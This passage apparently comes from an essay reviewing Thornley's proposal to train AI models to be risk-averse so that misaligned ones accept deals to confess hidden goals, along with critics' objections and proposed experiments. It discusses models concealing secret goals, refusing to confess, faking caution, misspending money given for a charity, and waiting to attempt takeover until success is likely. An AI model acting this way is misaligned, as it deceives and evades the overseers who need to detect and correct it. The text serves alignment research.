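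Critics also worry that **cautious misaligned models might refuse deals**, because admitting to a hidden goal is risky. Thornley expects such a model to reveal itself for about $1,000 that it could spend nearly as it liked. That seems right for a model with nothing to lose. But if the model is already sure of wages worth $400, its utility is 0.982, and an extra $1,000 can raise this by less than 0.02. It will therefore refuse to confess if it sees more than a 1.8% chance that it would lose everything by confessing. Paying models well to keep them from rebelling could thus make them less willing to confess, unless the developer can convince them that confession is safe.

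A related objection is that risk-averse models may just wait until a takeover is likely to succeed, whereas risk-neutral ones might try too early and get caught. A failed attempt would also convince more people of the danger than a confession in a laboratory. Thornley replies that the early attempt might succeed. He also suggests a demonstration that anyone with access could repeat: give the model some money, tell it to donate to a particular charity, and see whether it spends the money on something else.

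Thornley and the critics both think generalisation is the hardest question, and in particular whether risk aversion would survive severe misalignment. If training fails to give a model the goals its developers want, it may also fail to instil the right attitude to risk. Thornley isn't confident that training for risk aversion would succeed, but thinks the chances are good enough to justify larger experiments. The target is simple, and developers don't need to hit it exactly, because many different goals and degrees of caution would allow a deal. Models may also learn caution quickly. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Developers might therefore be able to instil caution before a model understands its situation well enough to fake it.

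Quick learning could also mean that the trait is shallow, and later training might remove it just as easily. Zhang, Dhoot and their colleagues trained ordinary open models, which had no known hidden goal to protect. A more relevant experiment would train a model to pursue a secret goal that needs a lot of resources, then train it to be risk-averse, and then offer it what looks like a real chance to pursue that goal.
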